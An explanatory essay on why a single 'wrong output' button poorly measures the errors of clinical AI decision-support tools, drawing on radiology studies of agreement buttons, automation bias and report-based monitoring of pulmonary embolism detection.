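# Designing user feedback for AI decision support beyond a wrong-output button

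## What a wrong-output button records

AI decision support is software that gives a professional a finding, a score or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. It might show a radiologist a head scan with a box around a suspected bleed, alert a ward nurse that a patient may be developing sepsis, or show a child welfare worker a risk score beside a new referral. Many of these tools let the user give feedback only through a button or tickbox that marks the output as wrong. The running count of clicks can be mistaken for a measure of how often the system errs.

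A click on the button is explicit feedback, as are ratings, stated reasons, corrections and comments, because the user is deliberately saying something about an output. Implicit feedback is what others can infer from the user's ordinary work, as when a radiologist reports "no haemorrhage" on a scan that the software flagged, or a doctor rewrites half of a drafted letter. A decision that departs from the system's recommendation is an override, and it is informative whether or not the user explains it. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of personalised recommendation feeds, notes that explicit feedback takes users more effort. It also found that the distinction between the two is becoming less clear, because people who know that their behaviour shapes a feed begin to behave with the feed in mind.

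Whether an output is wrong depends on the reference standard it is scored against, meaning the best available judgement of the right answer. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026) tested software that looks for eight abnormalities in ultrasound images. The study's reference standard was the majority view of three experts who judged each image, though they saw only single still images and did not know the eventual diagnosis. A click on "wrong" records one user's opinion at one moment, without any such standard. Settling who was right takes adjudication, in which a further expert reviews the disagreement.

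### What the feedback is for

Feedback can correct the current case. A radiologist who rejects a false mark may keep it out of the patient's record, and one click is enough for that, even if other users rarely click the button.

It can also improve the model. SAP's *User Feedback*, a design guide from the business software company, treats this as the whole point: it recommends collecting feedback for products that are meant to learn from use, lists a retraining infrastructure as a prerequisite, and places data for other kinds of manual analysis out of scope. A lopsided collection of errors can still be useful here. A thousand corrected mistakes may teach a model something even if users passed over ten thousand others. (The lopsidedness does some harm all the same. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats it as a central obstacle to training on user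 behaviour that some responses draw feedback more readily than others.)

Most of what follows concerns a different task, measuring performance over time. A hospital that bought a good system wants to know whether it is still good. Drift is the general name for a change in the system's performance, in its inputs or in how people use it. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and user behaviour can affect performance. In its request for public comment, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*, the agency asked how users' interactions with a device influence its performance over time. Answering that question requires a rate, which means knowing about the outputs nobody complained about as well as those somebody did.

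### When nobody clicks

Users leave nearly all outputs unrated, at least in the products with published counts. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns and in about 2% of conversations. Those users had no professional duty to respond, so the figures are weak evidence of what a radiologist would do. But they show that developers may have to interpret a lack of feedback on nearly all outputs.

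When a user doesn't press the button, the output may have been right, or it may have been wrong without the user noticing. The user may never have looked at it. Or the user may have seen the error and corrected it in the patient's report, but had no time to press the button or no reason to think that anyone reads the clicks. A log of which outputs users opened can identify most of the unread ones, but it cannot distinguish between the other cases.

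Users of chat products rarely click dislike, even when their behavior suggests they are dissatisfied. *UXBench* (2026), an evaluation of how people experience AI assistants, found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sampled sessions. It also found 10,337 instances of users repeating a request and 4,773 of users rephrasing one, over two hundred such signals for every dislike. A repeated request is weak evidence of a wrong answer, and the sorting was done by automatic rules with a language model as checker. Still, if even a small share of those repeats followed a bad answer, the dislike button missed most of the bad answers. The absence of a positive signal doesn't show that an answer was bad, either. *Unbiased Reward Modeling* gives the example of a satisfied user who does not copy the response.

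Unnoticed errors matter most because they reach the patient. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians as shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI output, and it doubts that they will review consistently. One reason is automation complacency, the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones. When a tool rarely errs, clinicians can become less vigilant and miss the few errors it does make. AHRQ also describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, and links it to time pressure and heavy workload.

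Several experiments indicate roughly how large the problem is, though none directly measured whether people noticed wrong output. They measured whether people followed it, which a person may do despite having doubts.

In the fetal ultrasound study, 13 physicians read 750 images with and without the software. They overruled the AI in about 30% of the cases where it had missed an abnormality. They overruled its false alarms in 23% or 24% of cases by most of the paper's figures (one passage has 30%). The software's maker, Sonio, co-authored the paper. Although the physicians left most of the AI's errors uncorrected, they caught many more abnormalities with the software than without it. Their sensitivity, the share of real abnormalities they caught, rose from 54.2% to 88.5%.

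*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable figure. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians answered each question alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could revise their own. When the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 64.6% of decisions. This design gave physicians an unusually good chance of noticing the AI's errors, because they had all committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. The figure also excludes physicians whose first answer was wrong, who were poorly placed to object.

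Experience in the field does not remove the problem. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The AI was simulated, so the result shows how supposed AI advice affects radiologists, not how any actual product performs.

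*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found that wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. This looks much milder than the figure from Chanda and colleagues, but the two aren't comparable. Chanda and colleagues counted only cases where the AI was wrong and the physician right, whereas the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right. For the same reason, the 7% can't be used as the rate at which people notice wrong advice.

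### When somebody does click

A click, like silence, can have several causes. The software may have reported a bleed where there is none, or found a real bleed but drawn the box in the wrong place. It may have found something real that has no bearing on the case, such as a long-healed fracture in a patient with a cough, or something relevant that arrived after the doctor had already acted. The doctor may also have clicked by mistake. A developer would respond to each of these differently, but a single button records them all the same way.

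Some clicks come from habit. The nursing commentary *Deciding with the machine* describes a nurse who has had dozens of false sepsis alarms over several weeks and now dismisses each new alarm by reflex. If a dismissal counts as "wrong", the tally goes up even though nobody has judged the output. In chatbot dialogues, negative feedback may also stem from a badly written prompt or a refusal to answer, as *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) points out.

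And the user may be the one who is mistaken. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, researchers in Singapore counted the readings on which radiologists and an AI system disagreed. Among consultants the AI was right in 174 of 319 such readings, or 55%; among junior residents it was right in 560 of 838, or 67%. Mostly the reader had missed a cancer that the AI had found. Had every disagreement produced a click on "wrong", more than half of the clicks would have landed on correct outputs. (Some readers would no doubt have looked again and dropped the objection.)

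Users can also be right in most disagreements. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports that, in children with brittle bones, radiologists were right in 76 of the 86 cases where five or more of them contradicted the AI. The contrast is partly due to method, since five radiologists in agreement are better evidence than one. Even so, it shows that no fixed share of disagreements can be counted as AI errors.

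Users may not be inclined to reconsider, either. In the survey *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 33 of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their own reading, and two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

### From errors to clicks

A short formula connects the system's errors with the clicks that reach the developer. It has four terms:

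- *e*, the error rate: the share of outputs that are wrong by the reference standard.
- *d*, the noticing rate: the share of wrong outputs that the user recognises as wrong.
- *r*, the reporting rate: the share of recognised errors that the user reports.
- *f*, the false report rate: the share of correct outputs that users mark wrong.

An error produces a click only if the user both notices and reports it, and correct outputs add some clicks of their own:

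**share of outputs marked wrong = *e·d·r* + (1 − *e*)·*f***

Suppose a hypothetical system produces 10,000 outputs, with *e* = 5%, *d* = 60%, *r* = 10% and *f* = 0.2%. It makes 500 errors, of which users notice 300 and report 30. They also mark 19 of the 9,500 correct outputs as wrong. The developer sees 49 clicks, 30 of them for real errors, while 470 errors go unreported. A developer who treated the clicks as a count of all errors would estimate the error rate at about 0.5%, a tenth of its true value.

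The underestimate would do little harm if it stayed constant, because a developer could still tell from the count whether wrong outputs were rising or falling. The next table changes the conditions in the same invented example.

| What changes | Real errors | Clicks on errors | Clicks on correct outputs | Total clicks | Errors unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 500 | 30 | 19 | 49 | 470 |
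| Error rate doubles to 10% | 1,000 | 60 | 18 | 78 | 940 |
| Reporting rate doubles to 20% | 500 | 60 | 19 | 79 | 440 |
| Error rate doubles, noticing rate halves to 30% | 1,000 | 30 | 18 | 48 | 970 |
| False report rate doubles to 0.4% | 500 | 30 | 38 | 68 | 470 |
| Error rate falls to 1% | 100 | 6 | 20 | 26 | 94 |

When the system makes twice as many errors, users click the button 78 times. When the errors stay the same but users report more of them, perhaps because someone asked them to at a staff meeting, they click it 79 times. Nobody could use the count to tell these cases apart. The row with 48 clicks is worse, because the errors have doubled but the dashboard shows no change. This could plausibly happen if a tool works well for a year, its users become less vigilant, and then a new scanner or a different patient population degrades the outputs.

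The last row, by contrast, shows that when a system is very good, most complaints about it are mistaken, because users have many correct outputs to mark by accident and few errors to find. A team that looked into those 26 clicks would find about 20 false reports and might reasonably conclude that the button is useless, even though 94 real errors went unreported.

There is some evidence that users' behaviour changes with exposure. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the later half. Either less scrutiny or better code could explain the rise. Yu and colleagues did not establish that more faults slipped through, so we don't know whether reviewers became less likely to notice them. The interface can also affect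 behaviour. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) includes a warning that even small interface changes can noticeably alter the amount and kind of implicit feedback, and moving or recolouring a button would probably change *r* too.

Adding a second button for good outputs does not solve the problem. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, considered a chatbot with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They assumed that every click is truthful, which sets *f* to zero, and merged noticing and reporting into one response rate. The three remaining unknowns are the share of good answers and the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users click. The product supplies only two counts, which gives what they call "two equations in three unknowns", so a good system and a bad one can produce identical feedback.

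They then tested it in simulation. They took 20,000 chatbot answers that GPT-4 had already scored and kept the roughly half that fell into clear topics. They hid the scores and generated artificial clicks, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. The true share of good answers was 62.5%, but the plain average of the clicks gave 26%. Statistical models given no firm outside knowledge of how people click were off by 22 to 33 percentage points. A model given rough assumptions about how often satisfied users respond, and how much more often dissatisfied ones do, estimated 54.8%, with a range of 37.6% to 72.0%.

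That is a real improvement, but the model's assumptions already matched the simulation in one respect. The model centred the response rate of satisfied users on 7%, which is also the average rate in the simulation. When Morandi and Viswanathan made dissatisfied users no more likely to respond than satisfied ones, the same model was off by 12.5 points and the plain average by only 2.5. Knowledge about the users can substitute for knowledge about the system only if it is correct, and designers cannot confirm that from the clicks.

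### What would separate the terms

The easiest remedy is to have an expert check every click. This separates true reports from false ones and estimates *f*, but it does not recover the error rate. In the table, the expert would find 60 real errors whether the system had become worse (60 of 78 clicks) or users had become more inclined to click (60 of 79).

To estimate *e*, somebody has to check a random sample of outputs against a reference standard, whether or not any user clicked the button. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend a small labelled set of this kind as a check on their own method. If the system also stores what the user decided, the wrong outputs in the sample help estimate *d*. A radiologist whose report contradicts a wrong output has very probably noticed the error, and one whose report repeats it probably has not. The inference is safer if the user recorded a view before seeing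 the output, because a user who agrees afterwards may only be deferring to it.

The reporting rate, *r*, is then the number of confirmed reports divided by the number of errors users noticed. If 5% of 10,000 outputs are wrong and users notice 60% of those errors, they notice about 300. If adjudication confirms 30 of the clicks, *r* is 10%. Each of these figures has sampling error, and the later discussion of measurement over time covers how large an audit has to be.

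Averages also don't show which errors users miss. Users may almost always catch a box drawn over plain bone but hardly ever catch a faint bleed that the AI missed, and an omission leaves nothing on the screen to click. The confirmed clicks then record the errors that users can already catch. Estimating *d* separately for false alarms and misses would show part of this, and a short list of reasons beside the button would distinguish a wrong location from a wrong finding. Finding the unnoticed misses requires someone to check outputs that no user flagged.

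## Agreement buttons in radiology

After reading a scan with AI, some radiologists press "agree" or "disagree" in their image-viewing software. In principle, this improves on a button that only marks errors, because developers can tell an output that somebody approved from one that nobody rated.

Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, describe an agreement button used in Moscow. An AI system searched mammograms for signs of breast cancer before a radiologist read them, and the radiologist could then record agreement or disagreement with its output. Thirty-three radiologists voluntarily sent 8,406 responses, 79.2% of them "agree". Between March 2021 and December 2022 the system processed 593,261 examinations from 112 medical facilities, so if the responses came from the same period, they cover about 1.4%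 of those examinations.

Vasilev and colleagues, two of whom work for the system's maker, call the 79.2% promising, but they did not rely on it to judge the system. Each month an expert radiologist also reviewed a random sample of examinations, 20 at first and later 80. In the second year the expert separately scored where the AI had placed its marks and how it had interpreted them, giving half credit if it had found only some of the abnormalities. The scores fell when a new expert took over, and Vasilev and colleagues attribute the fall to that change.

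The developer also added features that radiologists had asked for, including a standard grading of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Radiologists can't request a feature through a button with two options, so they must have asked some other way.

### The 70% figure

The most direct evidence on whether these buttons record agreement accurately comes from Geraldine Dean, who leads AI work at an NHS trust in England and at the diagnostics company Unilabs. Her team oversees fifteen AI products with more than a thousand users in seven countries. In March 2026 she described a set of cases in which her team knew that the radiologist and the AI had agreed every time, but the button had recorded agreement in only about 70% of them.

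The evidence for the 70% figure is weak. *How to Monitor AI in Radiology* is Balci's summary of a webinar, written for the blog of deepc, which hosted the webinar and sells software for monitoring AI. She cites no study for the figure and doesn't give the number of cases or radiologists, what the AI was meant to detect, or how the team established that the radiologists and the AI had agreed. The figure is therefore a reason to test other agreement buttons, but it shouldn't be used to correct their results.

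In the other 30% of cases, the radiologists may have pressed "disagree", or they may have pressed nothing and been counted as not agreeing. Fuller records could help distinguish between the possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The radiologist pressed neither option | A log that keeps "no response" apart from "disagree" |
| The radiologist pressed the wrong option by accident | Asking the radiologist soon afterwards |
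| The radiologist accepted the finding but objected to its location or size | A reason or comment attached to the response |
| The radiologist disagreed at first, then came round to the AI's view before finishing the report | The time of the press, compared with earlier drafts of the report |
| A few radiologists press "disagree" by habit or understand the question differently | Responses broken down by radiologist |
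| The radiologist and the AI had not really agreed | A second expert comparing a sample of reports with the AI's output |

The two published percentages don't distinguish between these possibilities. Balci interprets the gap as a difference between what clinicians believe they are doing and what the data show. That might be right if the clinicians pressed "disagree", but if they pressed nothing, the gap is weak evidence of what they believe.

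Mistaken presses can hide a real rise in disagreements when the button is used to track an AI system over time. Suppose radiologists agree with the AI on 950 of 1,000 scans and disagree on 50. They record every real disagreement, but also press "disagree" by mistake on 30% of the scans where they agree. The button then shows 335 disagreements, of which 285 are mistakes. If real disagreements double to 100, the button shows 370. A reviewer would see a rise of about 10% and might well attribute it to chance.

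If radiologists instead never press the wrong option but skip the button on 30% of the scans where they agree, disagreements make up 7% of the responses at first and about 14% after the doubling. These figures overstate the true rates of 5% and 10%, but they show the change. Both versions of the example would produce Dean's 70%, although the button works fairly well for monitoring in this version and is nearly useless in the earlier one.

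Dean's team also found that the button data matched the judgement of four independent radiologists less closely than figures that a language model derived from the AI outputs and written reports did. The comparison covered a thousand CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Balci doesn't say whether the 70% came from these scans, so the two results may not be independent.

Even if radiologists always used an agreement button accurately, it would measure only whether they agree with the AI. If the radiologist and the AI both miss a small clot, the radiologist will honestly click "agree" even though the AI is wrong.

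### One button for many findings

A tool that looks only for a brain haemorrhage gives the radiologist one claim to judge. Other tools list dozens of findings for each scan, which makes it unclear what an "agree" button refers to. One radiologist may press it only if every finding is right, while another may press it because the main finding is right and ignore a doubtful comment about an old rib fracture.

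If radiologists take the strict view, the agreement rate depends heavily on the number of findings. Suppose a radiologist agrees with any single finding 98% of the time and the findings are independent (real ones aren't, but the rate would still fall as findings were added). The radiologist would agree with everything in 98% of scans from a tool with one finding, 82% with ten findings and only 13% with a hundred, even though the tools were equally good at each finding. An update that adds findings can therefore lower the agreement rate without making anything worse. The Moscow developer added several findings during monitoring, including skin thickening and inverted nipples, so "agree" may not have meant the same thing before and after.

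If radiologists take the lenient view, the rate stays high and the button conceals errors in the minor findings.

A middle option between agreeing and disagreeing can be ambiguous. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) describes how 17 specialist radiologists checked sets of labels for chest X-rays. They could choose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree", and could add a comment unless they agreed with everything. Their instructions were to choose "Agree Mostly" when the labels were plausible, even if a finding was subtle or open to interpretation. Many people would instead take the words to mean that most of the labels were right. Without a comment, nobody can tell whether a radiologist who chose "Agree Mostly" was unsure about one faint nodule or thought that four labels out of five were right.

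Putting a button beside every finding would remove the ambiguity, but it would require too many presses to be practical. Dean's team monitored a neurological tool that produced over a hundred findings per scan, across 100,000 scans. One press per finding would have meant more than ten million presses. Balci also concludes that it is unrealistic to ask radiologists to confirm every finding. A department could ask users to press only beside the wrong findings, but it would then have to guess again what no press means for the others.

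### Getting people to record errors

When an AI tool takes measurements, users' corrections can serve as feedback. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the United States. Some described software that traces the outline of the heart or measures the alignment of the spine. Staff check the results and correct them if necessary, and the department records the corrections and discusses them at meetings on AI oversight. Reporting an error takes no extra work, because staff have to correct the number for the patient's record anyway.

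Tools that detect abnormalities usually need a separate step. The radiologists described several ways of flagging a case:

- saving it to a special folder or worklist in the image-viewing software, for later review with the AI team
- scanning a QR code that opens a structured form, which goes to the local AI leads
- uploading an anonymised copy to a secure server for the vendor

The local leads had time set aside to review the flagged cases. They told users what seemed to be causing the errors and passed the information on to the vendor. This is better than a button whose clicks nobody reviews, but it still collects only the cases that somebody chose to flag, including some that were merely interesting.

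Several radiologists said it was hard to get everyone to record errors consistently, even with a button on the screen. One said it depended on the person, since some colleagues felt motivated and others had no time. Another objected to calling an agreement button monitoring at all, saying "That's alert reporting", because it depends on who clicks, and "you often click the errors rather than the normals". A third pointed out that hospitals buy AI partly to reduce radiologists' workload, and a compulsory click on every scan works against this.

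If users tend to click on errors and skip normal scans, a voluntary button will make agreement look lower than it is. The Moscow figure of 79.2% might be too low for this reason, or too high if the 33 volunteers were unusually favourable towards the AI.

One interviewee partly solved this problem by regularly telling users what had come of their feedback. Without these updates, people went back to their old routines, and one or two updates were not enough. The advice is plausible, though it rests on one person's experience. A department that follows it should record the date it started, so that nobody later mistakes an increase in reports for an increase in errors.

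The other obstacle, and the one interviewees raised most often, is time. One had done the monitoring work without pay or any recognition of the hours. The Royal College of Radiologists, in its guidance *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, likewise describes infrastructure, expertise and funding as essential.

When Chow and colleagues held the interviews in 2024, ten of the 16 radiologists were not yet monitoring AI, mostly because their projects were still in early testing. The researchers chose people with experience of AI or an interest in it, so radiologists in general would probably be harder to persuade.

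### Who checks a rejection, and who gets the blame

At the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, speakers discussed a pilot project by the radiologist Peter Mildenberger to let radiologists reject an AI result from within the image-viewing software. According to Carey's trade-press report of the session, *ECR*, the consultant Sergey Morozov supported the idea but said "there should be somebody who will check what's actually rejected". Without that check, the software only collects radiologists' opinions, which can be wrong. In the Singapore mammography study, the AI was right in most of its disagreements with radiologists.

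The session did not settle who should do the checking. Morozov recommended a governance committee with the power to act on what it learns, up to withdrawing a product. A committee can decide how to respond to a pattern of errors, but someone still has to look at the scans, preferably neither the radiologist who made the rejection nor a vendor employee.

Some in the audience worried instead that a recorded disagreement with AI could be used against the radiologist. Suppose that the AI marks a nodule, the radiologist presses "reject", and a year later the patient turns out to have lung cancer. The log now contains a record that the radiologist received a warning and dismissed it. A hospital that stores the AI's output could reconstruct this from the written report, but the button makes it much easier to find. Pressing "agree" on a wrong output is not safe either, so a nervous radiologist may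 do best to press neither button.

Hugh Harvey, a radiologist who runs a consultancy on medical AI, replied that trends matter more than single cases. If every radiologist in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI has a problem, but if only one does, "then maybe you have a problem with that radiologist". This is sensible quality control, but it probably didn't reassure the people who asked, because it confirms that somebody might use the record to assess them.

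The rule can also go wrong, because the lone dissenter may be the only person still checking the AI's output carefully, or may read scans from a clinic where the AI performs badly. Trends in agreement are ambiguous too. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) found that radiologists in one hospital system at first rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings of pulmonary embolism, but only 12% by the second year. The rate could have fallen because the AI improved or because radiologists had stopped questioning its findings.

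Nobody at the session gave a figure for how many reports this fear suppresses, but a radiologist in a later interview study said that some doctors accept the AI's answer even when it is wrong because they are afraid to argue with it. If fear is a common reason for not reporting, it probably affects close calls the most, because the radiologist could turn out to be mistaken. The button would then mostly collect obvious errors, which do the least harm because everyone sees them.

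A department could reduce the fear by replacing names with codes before anyone reviews the feedback, and by promising not to use the feedback in staff appraisals. Codes would still allow the comparison between radiologists that Harvey wants. The feedback might still be used in a lawsuit, so radiologists should know in advance who can see it.

Reporting can also fail because it is inconvenient. Harvey said that a busy radiologist is not going to dig through documentation for an email address to report one case. He informally estimated that radiologists who use AI see discrepancies in perhaps 5% to 10% of their reports, many of them harmless, while the published safety data make the products look almost faultless. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* similarly argues that so few people report incidents with medical devices in general that hospitals probably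 can't rely on those reports to monitor AI.

Radiologists may sometimes press "disagree" only because the finding came too late. DI Europe's *AI after deployment*, another account of the session, includes Morozov's observation that AI results sometimes arrive after the radiologist has finished the report.

### More detail, but no more clicks

In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) asked what people would want in place of a bare button. They interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who used AI daily to read chest X-rays, and 10 experts who develop or study such systems. The radiologists considered it essential to have a way to give feedback. They wanted to mark an output as right or wrong, show where on the image the error was, and add a short comment if they wished.

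They had in mind systems that repeatedly mistake a nipple shadow, a heart monitor lead or a bit of bone for disease. Radiologists recognise these errors at once and find it irritating to see them again the next day. From a hundred clicks on "wrong", the developer would know that something was amiss but would need marks on the nipple shadows to know what to fix.

The AI experts agreed that marking an output right or wrong gave too little information. They wanted to know the type of error, the part of the body and anything about the case that might have caused the error, preferably from experienced doctors.

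Both groups also insisted that feedback must not slow anyone down. One AI expert wanted clinicians to give feedback every time they used the system, but with as little movement and clicking as possible. Speaking about interface design in general, the same expert said that "even one extra click is not okay if they do the task 100 times".

Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong propose a compromise in which the radiologist confirms or rejects the output with one click in the image viewer and can optionally mark the place or add a comment. In a table of design suggestions, they add a third choice, "Uncertain", which would at least let users record doubt without rejecting the output. They did not build or test any of this, and their interviewees had no common design to respond to, so the study shows what users ask for, not what they would do when busy.

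Asking for detailed feedback may slow radiologists down only slightly. The radiologists in the study read about 31 chest X-rays a day. If the AI were wrong on 10% of them, the top of Harvey's range, each radiologist would have about three errors a day to explain. At a hypothetical 20 seconds each, this would take a minute. Confirming the other 28 outputs takes more clicks and gives the developer less information, and Dean's result suggests that the confirmations may not be accurate. A department short of time could reasonably drop the confirmations, ask for details only on errors, and estimate agreement from the written reports.

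Missed findings take longer to explain than false alarms. The AI has already marked a false alarm on the image, so the radiologist can click on it, but a missed finding requires the radiologist to draw a new mark in the right place. An interface that treats the two alike will probably collect more detail about false alarms, even if missed findings are more dangerous.

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform for running imaging AI in hospitals that already uses a version of the two-step design. Readers can rate any output as they review it, and a negative rating opens a fixed questionnaire about the reason. A dashboard tracks the weekly approval rate, and a fall below a set threshold prompts a re-examination. Asking for a reason only after a negative rating avoids needless questions, but it also makes negative ratings slower to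 give than positive ones. Users in a hurry may learn to approve an output, or leave it unrated, to avoid the form, which would inflate the approval rate. Letting users skip the questionnaire would reduce this temptation, but some negative ratings would then lack a reason.

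## Comparing AI with the radiologist's report: pulmonary embolism

Radiologists already write a report on every scan they read. If the AI flags a blood clot and the radiologist reports none, the hospital can detect the disagreement without asking the radiologist for anything more. Several hospitals have collected this implicit feedback on a large scale for pulmonary embolism.

A pulmonary embolism is a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, often after travelling there from a vein in the leg or pelvis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) puts the death rate above 30% without treatment and below 10% with it. When doctors suspect an embolism, they order a CT scan with an injected dye that makes the blood vessels look bright white. The radiologist then searches hundreds of cross-sectional images for dark patches where a clot has kept the dye out.

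Pulmonary embolism suits this comparison because doctors order the scan to answer one question, and the AI and the radiologist both answer it yes or no.

### From report to disagreement

The hospital first has to collect the AI's output and the final report for each scan. It then classifies each report as positive or negative for pulmonary embolism, compares this with the AI's answer, and sends any disagreements to an expert to resolve. In *Monitoring AI Performance After Deployment*, Maehara, Guyant and colleagues (2025) automated every step before the expert's review, using an open-source language model to read the reports.

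Radiologists write reports in prose, which can be hard to reduce to a yes or a no. "No evidence of embolism" is easy to classify, but a report may also say that a small clot can't be excluded, that the patient moved and blurred the images, or that an old clot hasn't changed since last year. If the AI is meant to detect only new clots, a report of an old one will look like a disagreement even though neither the AI nor the radiologist is wrong.

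Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, avoided much of this difficulty by making radiologists fill in a yes-or-no field in the report. A language-processing program then read every report as a check, and people reviewed any report where the program and the field differed (Carey, 2024, *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*). Another approach is to have a language model read only the impression, the short summary of the radiologist's conclusions. Mahyoub, Dougherty and Shukla developed such a system in *Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o*.

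### Who was right at Northwell

Northwell compared radiologists' reports with the output of an AI tool made by Aidoc on 32,501 scans, taken over about a year and a half. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the two agreed on 97.8% of scans. They agreed on 98.18% of the scans where the AI found no clot and 93.75% of those where it found one. Specialist chest radiologists reviewed every disagreement and sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of them.

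These percentages imply roughly the following numbers of scans.

| | Report says clot | Report says no clot |
|---|---|---|
| **AI says clot** | 2,470 | 160 (radiologist right in 85.6%) |
| **AI says no clot** | 540 (radiologist right in 89.8%) | 29,330 |

The AI was therefore right in about 80 disagreements. In about 24 of them, it found a clot that the radiologist had missed. In the other 55 or so, the radiologist had reported a clot that the adjudicators did not accept. Northwell's process allowed the patient's report to be amended when the adjudicator found it wrong, so the check could correct individual cases as well as measure the AI's performance.

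Overall agreement was 97.8% both when the team presented its results in December 2024 and when it published them, but the adjudicators' verdicts differed. Carey reported that in the presented results, the AI had been right in 163 of 708 disagreements, or 23%. The published figure for the same number of scans is 11%, and neither news report explains the change. A hospital that relies on adjudication should probably have a second expert repeat some cases, and should hide which answer came from the AI, since an adjudicator may tend to side with a colleague.

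Northwell's radiologists had also seen the AI's result before they signed their reports. If the AI marked a clot that a radiologist would otherwise have missed, and the radiologist then reported it, the scan counts as an agreement. The 11% therefore understates how often the AI was right when an unaided radiologist would have been wrong.

The balance can look very different when radiologists work alone. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared an AI's output on existing scans of 3,316 patients with the radiologists' reports. Experts reviewed the disagreements and found that the radiologists had missed 60 clots and wrongly reported nine, while the AI had missed 23 and wrongly reported two. The AI was right in 69 of 94 disagreements, or 73%. The patients also differed (more than a fifth of them had a clot, against about a tenth at Northwell), so we can't attribute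 the whole difference between the two results to the Northwell radiologists having seen the AI's output. Still, Northwell's 89% is not a general measure of how much better radiologists are than AI.

### Errors that both make

Comparing the AI's result with the radiologist's report can't reveal a clot that both missed, and neither can an agreement button. Such a scan is among the 29,330 in the bottom right of the table, where the AI and the radiologist agree and no adjudicator reviews the scans.

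This affects the Northwell study's most impressive figure. Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, who directs AI at the medical school affiliated with Northwell, said that radiologists working with the AI found 99.2% of the clots (their sensitivity). The numbers in the table give almost exactly this figure if the total includes only clots that the radiologist or the AI found. If both had missed a clot in 0.5% of the scans they agreed were clear, there would be about 147 more clots and the radiologists' sensitivity would be about 94.5%, but every agreement rate in the study would stay the same.

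Deference to the AI makes the problem worse. If the AI misses a clot that a radiologist reading alone would have found, the radiologist may look less carefully because the AI found nothing, and miss it too. The scan is then counted in the bottom right of the table instead of the bottom left. Disagreement falls and the AI appears more sensitive, even though the AI hasn't changed and the patient has gone untreated.

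To find shared errors, somebody has to re-read scans on which the AI and the radiologist agree. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* describes a study in which two more senior radiologists independently reviewed every scan. The researchers then excluded scans on which the experts couldn't reach a confident consensus, which probably removed some of the hardest ones. Re-reading every scan is too expensive for routine monitoring, but a hospital can re-read a random sample.

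Even visible disagreements are easy to misinterpret. Williams, Gandomi and colleagues, in *Sociodemographic disparities in diagnostic discordance between radiologists and a commercial AI algorithm*, analysed 29,492 Northwell scans and found that the odds of disagreement were 65% higher for patients over 65 and 25% higher for Black patients. They interpret this as a disparity in the AI's performance. That may be right, but they measured disagreement, not error. In the table above, the AI disagreed with about 18% of the reports that found a clot and about 0.6% of those that didn't. A group in which clots are more common would therefore have more disagreements even if the AI worked equally well for everyone. Williams and colleagues adjusted for factors including age, race and clinical setting, but not for whether the patient had a clot. Adjudicated errors, counted separately for patients with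 and without clots, would be better evidence of bias.

### Why rejections fell

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed a large US academic health system that introduced an AI tool at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. When the AI finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert with a preview image and a heat map over the suspicious area. The study covers 117,063 scans, but almost half predate the AI, and the researchers could compare the AI with the radiologist on 53,880.

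In the first year, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the AI's positive findings, meaning their reports said there was no clot. The rejection rate fell to about 12% by the second year and then roughly levelled off. Throughout, radiologists reported a clot in 2% to 3% of the cases where the AI found none.

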